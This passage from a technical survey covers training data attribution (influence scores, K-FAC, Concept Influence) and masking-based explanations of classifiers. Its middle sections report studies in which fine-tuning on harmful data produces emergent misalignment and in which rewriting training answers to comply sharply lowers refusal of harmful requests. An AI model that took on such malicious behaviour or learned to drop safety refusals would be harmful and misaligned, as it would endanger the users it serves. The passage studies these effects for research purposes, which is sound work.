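2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
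4. Compute influence scores for these questions and count how many of the ten top-ranked sentences have the property.

The study covered four points of English grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are correct. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The study ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, to focus on the difference between the two.

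The table shows results for GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences that have the property. "Plain gradients" means gradient similarity with no curvature correction.

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, property removed | Plain gradients | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
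| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

In three of the four cases, removing the property lowered accuracy to about chance or below, which confirms that the model had depended on the removed sentences. In the fourth case, "there are", the second model still did well, perhaps because the filter missed some examples. K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods throughout. TrackStar did worse than plain gradients on the questions with "which", although Sindlinger and colleagues call plain gradients consistently the weakest.

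BM25 matched K-FAC on "which", and all ten of its top-ranked sentences for "himself" had the property. The "himself" case is easy for a keyword search because the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". The influence methods used the same pair but still mostly ranked other sentences higher.

Many of those other sentences were related to the test. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also links a male subject to a male pronoun. For "anymore", some top sentences contained a negation but no word like "anymore", and others contained such a word but no negation. These sentences may well have helped the model, but Sindlinger and colleagues never retrained without them, so we can't tell from the experiment which ones helped and which were merely similar.

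If influence scores reflect what the model learned, they should find the property more often for questions the model learned from the removed sentences than for other questions. In this indirect test, they generally did, but the difference was small for "himself" and "which", where the scores may largely reflect similarity to the test sentence.

The amount of training mattered most for "himself", and results for the other properties varied little with it. K-FAC found the "himself" property much more often in models trained on less text, while models trained on more text drew on a wider range of related sentences. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding of greater abstraction in larger models. However, with 68 million training tokens, removing the sentences with "himself" raised accuracy from 58 to 62 per cent, so it is doubtful that the smallest model had learned the rule from them.

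The incorrect sentence also helps the methods, but users rarely have one. With the correct sentence alone, the rankings stayed much the same for "there are" and "which", but for "himself" and "anymore" the methods found the property only when the two sentences were compared.

### Facts that survive removal

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested facts that relate two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They trained a model on Wikipedia and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of a question. The model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts whose entities appeared together at least ten times. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both entities of a learned fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare.

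The new model failed on only 261 of the learned facts and still got about 400 right. Sindlinger and colleagues' matching of names may have missed some sentences, but a model can also guess many facts from other patterns, such as which cities it sees most often. The new model also got about 160 facts right that the first had missed. They explain that once "Warsaw" is gone, it no longer competes as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Some of the 261 failures could be similar side effects rather than the result of removing the text that taught the fact.

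For these 261 facts, at most 26 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities with any of the influence methods. With K-FAC, 19 per cent mentioned both and 66 per cent mentioned only one. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Mentions of one entity are far more common than mentions of both, so the model could plausibly learn from them which answers are likely, but some may rank highly only because of this scaling.

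To separate these explanations, researchers could remove only the top-ranked sentences that do not state the fact, retrain the model, and compare the result with removing the same number of random sentences that mention the same entities. If the model lost more facts when the top-ranked sentences were removed, this would show that sentences with high influence scores can teach a fact without stating it.

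### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

An influence score usually starts from the loss on one answer, so incidental words in that answer can affect the ranking. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by changing the target function. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can find a direction v in these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice. If a(x) stands for the activations on a test input x, the new target is

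f = v · a(x),

which measures how far the activations on x point towards the trait. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The method still needs a test input, and because activations at one layer depend only on the layers up to it, the score ignores any changes in later layers.

Kowal and colleagues tested whether top-ranked training examples taught *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, offensive opinions, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each data set was harmless. They then removed the examples ranked highest or lowest, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the answers for malice from 0 to 100.

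Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence scores on all four data sets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on all of them. For insecure code, the rating was near 1 after training on all the data and about ten times as high after training on only the top-ranked examples. These results are strong evidence that the top-ranked examples, as a group, taught the behaviour.

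The two methods also ranked examples on different subjects highest. In one case, the model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and free speech law. The training examples with the most ordinary influence were about subjects such as legal terms and tax relief, while those with the most Concept Influence were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

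#### Cheaper versions and where they fail

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as ordinary influence scores, so Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as plain gradient methods do, and ignore how the parameters link the activations on different texts. What remains is whether lowering the loss on a training example would move its activations along v. The *projection difference* estimates this by comparing the training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt before fine-tuning:

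v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer).

The *vector filter* uses only the first term, without subtracting the measurement for the model's own answer. Suppose one training answer measures 5 along v and the model's own answer measures 4.5, while for a second example the values are 3 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although the model already behaves that way and has little to learn from it. The projection difference is 0.5 for the first example and 3 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

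Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The two faster methods worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with harmful opinions, and could then beat ordinary influence scores. They did much worse under *distribution shift*, when the training data and test questions differ. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than either influence method. A wrong sum does not look malicious, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model malicious. Finding such examples requires estimating the effect of training on them, which the vector filter does not do and the projection difference does only roughly.

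On a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice rating of 0.8. These malice ratings are all very low on a scale of 100, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on harmful data.

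### Deleting, repeating or rewriting

In the misalignment experiments, half the data taught the harmful behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied a behaviour less concentrated in the data: declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to score the training examples. They selected the 2.5 per cent with the highest scores, which should encourage the behaviour, and the 2.5 per cent with the lowest, which should discourage it. They then fine-tuned again after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their answers, and did the same with random examples for comparison.

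Luo and colleagues found weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, when they deleted the top-ranked examples or doubled their weight. Rewriting the answers in those examples had much larger and more consistent effects. The models declined more often when the new answers declined to respond, and less often when the new answers attempted a response. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

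They repeated the experiment on the refusal of harmful requests, using the largest model. These are its scores on two safety tests, where higher is safer:

| Change to the selected examples | WildGuard, highest scores | WildGuard, random | HarmBench, highest scores | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Deleted | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Given double weight | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
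| Rewritten to refuse | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

If the selected examples had taught the model to refuse, deleting them should have made it less safe and doubling their weight should have made it safer, but neither happened consistently. Rewriting them to show compliance made the model far less safe, and on these two tests it reduced safety more than rewriting random examples did. On a third test, rewriting random examples lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.35, almost as much as rewriting the selected ones, which lowered it to 0.33.

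Rewriting the selected examples as refusals also halved the model's XSTest score, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model now refused harmless requests. But rewriting them as compliant answers lowered the score by the same amount, so excessive refusal can't be the whole explanation.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores are useful for choosing where to intervene, even when reweighting the chosen examples has little effect. This helps someone who wants to change a model, but it doesn't show that the original examples taught the behaviour. Rewriting an example also adds a new lesson, which may account for most of the effect. Many of the selected prompts were questions that the model should decline, including some that the original answer had attempted, so they are good places to teach a model to decline regardless of what the original examples taught.

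Deletion may have had a weak effect because the scores are wrong, or because other examples produce the same behaviour and enough of them remain after 2.5 per cent of the data is removed. Deleting larger shares, some chosen by score and others at random, would help distinguish these explanations.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of attribution method would matter less if different methods ranked the same training examples highest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text representations from a separate model, or shared words. For each combination of model and task, the study scored 1,000 training documents with every method.

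Rank correlations were low between methods that used different kinds of information, and negligible between gradients and separate text representations. Even methods that used the same kind of information often agreed only moderately. Manual inspection suggested that keyword methods often matched repeated phrases in the prompts. Gradients and internal states grouped examples by behaviour, for instance putting refusals of harmful requests together with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff.

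Schoenegger and Roth also drew random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 0.65 only for keyword methods and separate text representations. Gradient similarity predicted the pairwise rankings from Hessian-based influence scores well, although the rank correlation between the two methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth infer that two methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

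That inference is doubtful because their prediction formula can reverse the order of the scores, so a method that ranks every document in exactly the opposite order counts as perfectly predictable. For random pairs, an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of roughly 0.5 or −0.5. A high accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the methods ranked documents similarly for some test texts and in roughly opposite orders for others.

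Two implementations of the same method can also produce different rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC and EK-FAC scores from shortened gradients with scores computed using Grosse and colleagues' approach, which compresses the target's gradient instead. Over 16 pairs of test sentences for each point of grammar, the average rank correlations between the two approaches ranged from 0.20 to 0.75. The share of top-ten sentences with the property, however, was always within six percentage points of the best version's. The implementations often ranked individual sentences differently but placed similar kinds of sentence at the top, so a top-ranked list may be better evidence of what kind of text mattered than of which particular texts did.

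Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing two methods of the same kind when using one that takes little compute to narrow the search for one that takes more. By this standard, a keyword filter is a poor first step before computing influence scores.

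## Whether a masked input reveals how the model reads the full one

Researchers can measure the effect of removing part of an input exactly by masking that part and running the model once, but the result is harder to interpret. A photograph with 95 per cent of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, which therefore did not train the model to respond to it in any particular way. The model's output on the remaining pixels may have little to do with why it recognized the whole photograph.

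Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a version of this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a model's confidence falls when we replace a word, the replacement certainly caused the fall. But readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and this one may not. Suppose we train a network to judge the sentiment of single words, then explain its output on "awful" by replacing the word with a special mask token and comparing the two outputs. The sentiment data never contained that token, so the output on it depends largely on the random seed and the training settings.

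### Masks that look like something

A mask can also push the model towards a particular class. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, and the image network ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Blacking out half of each image at random shifted the predictions towards a few classes, such as mazes, crosswords and cartons. Even removing the least relevant patches first changed many predictions.

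This bias made LIME's explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight mask colours, and the regions it selected were barely more consistent across colours than random selections would be. Removing LIME's top regions also changed the network's predictions no faster than removing random ones.

One remedy is to leave the masked patches out altogether, which is possible with vision transformers because they process an image as a set of patches. When Jain and colleagues did this, predictions stayed stable under much heavier removal, and LIME's selections clearly beat random ones. Painting the patches black doesn't work, even with a vision transformer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant areas of a brain scan, and the model changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" while the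 tumour was still visible.

### One photograph, five mask values

Suppose a crude classifier measures brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and calls an animal a wolf if the background is brighter than the animal by at least 0.2. In one photograph, the snow has a brightness of 0.9 and the animal 0.2, a difference of 0.7. The table shows the difference after masking:

| Replacement for masked parts | Only the animal kept | Only the background kept | Nothing kept | Smallest sufficient subset |
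|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | Background |
| White (1) | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | Animal |
| Average brightness (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | Either one |
| Blur | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Empty set |
| Generated content | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | Background |

The classifier always compares the two parts, so the answer changes only with the mask value. The classifier treats a black patch as a dark animal and a white patch as snow. Blurring preserves enough contrast that the decision stays the same even when both parts are blurred. The last row assumes a generator that usually fills in forest behind a dark animal.

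The mask value also matters in practice. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) tested subsets of pixels that the sufficient-subset search had found for a classifier of handwritten digits. The decision stayed the same for 98 per cent of the subsets when an attacker could shift each of the other pixels by up to 0.12, for 91 per cent when the other pixels had random values, and for only 46 per cent when they were set to zero.

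### Questions reduced to a word or two

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a text as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They tested three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, and on average about two words remained.

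In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people saw such fragments instead of the full questions, their score fell from 81 to 32 on questions about paragraphs and from 76 to 41 on questions about pictures. When asked to choose between a fragment and a random selection of words of the same length, they showed almost no preference.

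These fragments make more sense given that the model still had the whole paragraph or picture. If a paragraph about Tesla mentions only one thing that money could buy, a model may find the answer without the question. The model would then be using a real shortcut, and the fragment "did" would correctly show that it barely used the question.

Feng and colleagues instead attribute the results to overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. They fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about the fragments, then ran the reduction again. The shortest fragments that preserved the answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words for questions about paragraphs, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for sentence pairs and from 2.3 to 2.9 for questions about pictures. Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed. Models can therefore perform equally well on complete inputs but have different sufficient subsets, which suggests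 that the subsets depend partly on behaviour that accuracy on complete inputs doesn't measure.

### Five per cent of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the sufficient-subset search to photographs. They kept the 5 per cent of pixels that the search masked last in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to zero, the average value. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they kept 10 per cent and sped up the search by using gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time.

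They then trained new networks on the selected pixels alone, and others on random pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the new networks tested on images masked in the same way as their training images:

| Data and network | Original, full images | Original, selected pixels | Original, random pixels | New, selected pixels | New, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
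| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the original networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on full images. Four people who saw 100 of these masked images recognized 19 per cent of them, compared with 68 per cent when half the pixels remained.

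Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on real statistical patterns that mean nothing to people. They call this reliance *overinterpretation*. On ImageNet, many of the selected pixels lay near the edge of the photograph. They fell on the plate and table in a photo of a pizza, and on the sky in a photo of a traffic light. Such backgrounds help predict the label, so a network could well have learned to use them.

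The other reading is that the subsets are artefacts of the search. For one CIFAR-10 image, the search tries 524,800 masked versions, always keeping the one with the highest output, so it has many chances to find an unnatural image that the network happens to classify confidently. This would explain why the subsets rarely work for other networks. One ResNet18 classified 95 per cent of its own subsets correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 26 per cent of them correctly. The two networks could instead be using real but different patterns, as Carter and colleagues believe. The search certainly affects where the pixels lie. ResNet20's selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge, but moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random.

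### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a way to test attribution methods by retraining on masked images, called *remove-and-retrain* (ROAR). Researchers replace the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, then train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall a lot.

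Masking part of an input can lower a model's accuracy by removing information or by making the input unlike those the model was trained on. Retraining the model on masked inputs helps separate these two effects. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unmasked images fell from 77 to 0.5 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on the masked images reached 64 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained plenty of information, and most of the first model's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with masked images.

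Another test used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but when the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

But the retrained network is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow behind them. If we grey out the snow and retrain, the new classifier can learn to recognize fur instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, which is useful for studying a data set but doesn't explain a particular prediction.

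A retrained network can also learn from the mask itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the mask alone can reveal the class. If a method always removes a round area from photographs of balls, a network can recognize balls by the round hole. The paper proposes ROAD, an alternative to ROAR that fills the holes with noisy values interpolated from nearby pixels, which makes the mask hard to detect.

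This problem probably affects Carter and colleagues' retraining test. Their search chose pixels in both the training and test images to preserve the original network's prediction, so the choice of pixels could encode that prediction. The results from training one network on pixels chosen by another suggest that it did. ResNet20 reached 92.5 per cent accuracy when trained on full images, but 94.9 per cent when trained on the 5 per cent of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen. ResNet18 reached 95.2 per cent on full images, but only 92.5 per cent on the pixels ResNet20 had chosen. In both cases, the new network's accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels, as one would expect if it was recovering that network's predictions from the choice.

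The results for random pixels don't have this flaw, because the choice of pixels reveals nothing about the class. They show that a random 5 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image's pixels contains enough information for about 50 per cent accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. The original networks did no better than chance on random pixels, and they may not have used this information when classifying full images.

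### Filling the gaps realistically

Another reply is to replace the masked parts with plausible content. FIDO, from *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), does this with a generative network that fills in the missing region to match the rest of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that FIDO's objective is otherwise much like that of the preservation game, with a penalty on the size of the mask.

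The quality of the completions depends on the generator. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) combined LIME with such a generator, and linked the improvement in LIME's robustness on some kinds of image to how well the generator could paint them. But a good generator, given a wolf's body, may paint the head back in, and the classifier then recognizes the wolf partly from the painted head. A subset can therefore pass this test because the rest of the image is easy to predict from it, even if the classifier would not recognize the subset by itself.

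Replacing removed words with sampled ones has not solved the problem for text. Hase and colleagues removed random words from sentences in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they hid the words from the network's attention or replaced them with the mask token. Accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points lower when they averaged over replacements sampled from a language model. They take higher accuracy as a sign that an input is more familiar to the model, but this seems an unfair test of sampled words, because a fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label.

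### Training on masked inputs

Training on masked texts can make masked inputs less unusual for a model. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy that kept only 5 to 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. With this training, the choice of mask value hardly mattered.

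Training on masked texts also eliminated some apparently sufficient subsets. On sentence pairs, the best subsets from a random search left an ordinary model 1.5 points more confident than the full text did, whereas the best subsets for a model trained on masked texts left it 15 points less confident. This is direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs can make subsets look more sufficient than they are, although results changed little on the other data sets.

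Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged but replace its class scores, z, with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a randomly masked input matches the original prediction on the full one. On brain scans, this improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The correction needs access only to the model's outputs, but the explanations then describe the corrected scores rather than the original ones.

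#### Sufficient subset training

Random masking may hide features that the model needs, so Bassan, Eliav and Gur train the model to choose for itself what to keep. In *sufficient subset training*, the network has two outputs: a prediction, and a number between 0 and 1 for each input feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The network then processes the input again with everything else masked. Training minimizes

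prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size of the explanation.

The faithfulness loss is small when the masked input gets the same prediction as the full one, and size is measured by the L1 norm of the feature scores. The masked features can be set to a fixed value, set to random values, or changed slightly by an attacker trying to alter the prediction.

The table compares the resulting explanations with those that the sufficient-subset search finds for ordinary networks. "Held" is the share that preserved the decision. The test was an attack on the other pixels for images, and the mask token for text:

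| Data | Search: size | Search: held | Trained: size | Trained: held | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 98.1% | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 84.6% | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 22.6% | 97.9% | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 12.7% | 49.3% | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |

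The explanations held more often on all five data sets, but they were larger on four. Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more when it includes an attack. But an explanation for an ImageNet photograph then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with more than four minutes for the search.

The image results are weak evidence about heavy masking, because the attack changed each pixel by at most 0.12 and so left most of the picture visible. A version for MNIST kept 0.65 per cent of the image, about five pixels, and replaced the rest with random values, yet it preserved 99 per cent of decisions. Five pixels seem too few to show which digit someone wrote. As with jointly trained generators and predictors, the network may have learned to encode its prediction in its choice of pixels and decode it on the second pass.

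Even without a code, the explanation applies only to the newly trained network and can't show why an existing one made a decision. The new network also may not use the chosen features when it sees the full input. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes a classifier that makes its decision from an image it has masked itself. The masks are faithful to that decision by construction, but the researchers had to test separately whether the masks explained the classifier's predictions on unmasked images.

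### Experiments that could separate the two readings

Researchers could first test how much the choice of pixels reveals by training a classifier on Carter and colleagues' masks alone, with every kept pixel white and every other pixel black. If the classifier came close to 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the retraining result would not be evidence of patterns in the images.

They could also test the selected pixels with EVAL-X, a separate classifier that *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposes for detecting private codes. EVAL-X is trained on randomly masked inputs, so it can handle missing pixels, and the random masks contain no code for it to learn. If it predicted the class much better from the selected pixels than from random ones, the selected pixels would contain real evidence for the class, but the test would not show whether the original network used that evidence.

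One could test the original network by copying the selected pixels from a photograph of a ship into photographs of other things, leaving 95 per cent of each photograph unchanged. If the network relies on those pixels, its score for "ship" should rise more than when the same number of pixels are copied from random positions in the ship photograph. If the selected pixels raise the score only against a blank background, masking probably created the effect. Deleting the pixels from the ship photograph would be less informative, because the network may still recognise the ship from what remains.

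When the sufficient subset lies in the background, new photographs could show whether the network relies on the background in full images, without any masking. A network that recognizes traffic lights by the sky should often miss one photographed against a brick wall. It should make fewer such mistakes with objects whose sufficient subsets lie on the objects themselves.

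## How subset explanations relate to attribution scores

The methods described so far return either a score for each element or a set of elements, and users often convert one into the other. Someone with influence scores may want ten examples to inspect, and someone with a subset may want to know which member matters most. The conversion is easy, but a subset chosen using accurate scores can still be a bad one.

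### Converting one into the other

To turn scores into a subset, one can:

- take the k elements with the highest scores;
- add elements in order of score until their scores sum to the required output;
- add elements in order of score, and run or retrain the model each time, until the output itself reaches the threshold.

Only the last rule checks the subset on the model.

A greedy subset search also yields scores, because it picks elements in order. Chen and colleagues treat the image regions picked first as the most influential, and measure each later region's contribution by the gain from adding it. During training, they penalize the model for relying on the top region if it lies outside the area a person has marked as relevant. They also penalize reliance on later regions outside that area, in proportion to each region's gain.

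When elements are added one at a time, their gains always sum to the full output minus the output with nothing present, but each element's gain can depend on the order. In the three-element example, the output is 0.9 whenever c is present, 0.8 when only a and b are present, and 0 otherwise. If c is added first, it gets the whole 0.9. Adding a, then b, then c gives them gains of 0, 0.8 and 0.1.

### Shapley values

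The *Shapley value*, which comes from a 1953 paper on cooperative games, is an element's average gain over all possible orders:

| Order | Gain of a | Gain of b | Gain of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b, a, c | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

For n elements, the Shapley value of element i is the sum, over every subset S without i, of

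|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)).

The fraction is the share of orders of the elements in which exactly the members of S come before i. Ten elements have about 3.6 million orders, so software usually averages over a random sample of them.

The *leave-one-out score*, which influence functions estimate for training examples, uses only the gain an element brings when it joins last. With a decision threshold of 0.7, the two kinds of score lead to these subsets:

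| Score | a | b | c | Top element | Add until scores sum to 0.7 | Add until output reaches 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | {c} | Never reached | {c} |
| Shapley | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | {c} | {a, c} or {b, c} | {c} |

Both scores identify c as the smallest sufficient subset. The Shapley values also show that a and b contribute, which the leave-one-out scores do not show. But neither score shows that a and b are sufficient together, or that flipping the decision requires removing c and either a or b.

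Adding up the Shapley values gives the wrong subsets here. An additive model with weights of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.63 for a, b and c would have the same Shapley values, but its minimal sufficient subsets would be {a, c} and {b, c}, and its minimal flipping sets would be {c} and {a, b}. In the actual example, the minimal sufficient subsets are {c} and {a, b}, and the minimal flipping sets are {a, c} and {b, c}.

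This loss of information is general. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, point out that a set function on n elements can vary in 2ⁿ − n − 1 independent ways without changing any Shapley value, which is four ways for three elements and more than a million for twenty.

### When scores and subsets agree

If the set function is additive, each element's leave-one-out score and Shapley value both equal its weight, so the k elements with the highest scores form the best subset of size k.

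The ranking also holds when the output is an increasing function of a weighted sum, as in logistic regression. Carter and colleagues prove that their search then returns the features that contribute most to the sum, and that no other subset of the same size gives a higher output. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values rank the features in the same order. However, the scores no longer add up to a subset's output, so one still has to run the model to find how many features are enough.

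### Carter and colleagues' comparison

Neural networks rarely have such a simple form, so Carter and colleagues tested how well scores select subsets in practice. They compared their sufficient-subset search with three scoring methods:

- *Integrated gradients* moves the input gradually from a baseline, such as the average input, to its actual value. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the feature's total change.
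- LIME uses the weights of a sum fitted to random subsets.
- Single-feature masking records how far the output falls when one feature is masked.

They first took as many top-scoring words as their own search had selected. These subsets often failed to preserve the decision. They then added words in order of score until the output reached the threshold, which made the subsets longer. The table gives the median and greatest length, as a share of the text, for networks predicting three ratings from beer reviews:

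| Method | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient-subset search | 3.9%, 17.3% | 2.6%, 10.6% | 2.4%, 13.7% |
| Single-word masking | 5.1%, 18.3% | 3.0%, 14.9% | 2.8%, 11.8% |
| LIME | 7.2%, 84.0% | 3.7%, 98.2% | 3.0%, 57.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7%, 89.7% | 3.7%, 89.3% | 3.2%, 56.1% |

The differences are modest for the typical review. They are striking in the worst cases, but these may reflect how the scores were computed and tested more than a weakness of scores in general. The network represents each word by 100 numbers, and Carter and colleagues added up the absolute values of the integrated gradients for these numbers, so a word that counts strongly against the decision ranks as high as one that supports it. LIME deletes words, whereas the test replaced them with an average. Single-word masking has neither problem, and its subsets were nearly as short as those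 from the full search.

An experiment on DNA sequences also added bases until their integrated gradients summed to the required output. The model's output on the resulting subsets often fell below that threshold, as expected when the bases' effects are not additive.

### Choosing training examples by score

Selecting examples by score can also produce a poor training set, even when the set function is submodular and never decreases as examples are added. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, proves this using duplicates. Suppose there are 11 groups of ten identical examples, and we want the most valuable set of ten examples. Including any member of a group adds that group's full value, and further members add nothing. One group is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.99 each.

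Each example's Shapley value is a tenth of its group's worth, so the ten highest-scoring examples are all copies from the first group, with a total value of 1. Taking one example from each of ten groups, including the first, gives 9.91. Adaptive greedy selection finds this set because a second copy adds nothing once the first has been selected. The leave-one-out scores are all zero, since removing one example leaves other copies of it in place. Selecting by these scores is therefore random, which works badly if most groups are worth little.

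In such cases, selecting examples by either score can achieve only a fraction of the best possible value, and that fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Choosing examples at random with probabilities proportional to their Shapley values doesn't solve the problem, even if one recalculates the values after each choice.

The scores work better if no example is too redundant. Suppose the function is submodular and every example keeps at least half of its standalone gain when all the others are present. Then the k examples with the highest leave-one-out scores have at least half the value of the best set of k examples. This is because their value is at least the sum of their scores, which is at least the sum of the best set's scores, which is at least half of the best set's value. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* proves guarantees of this kind for both scores.

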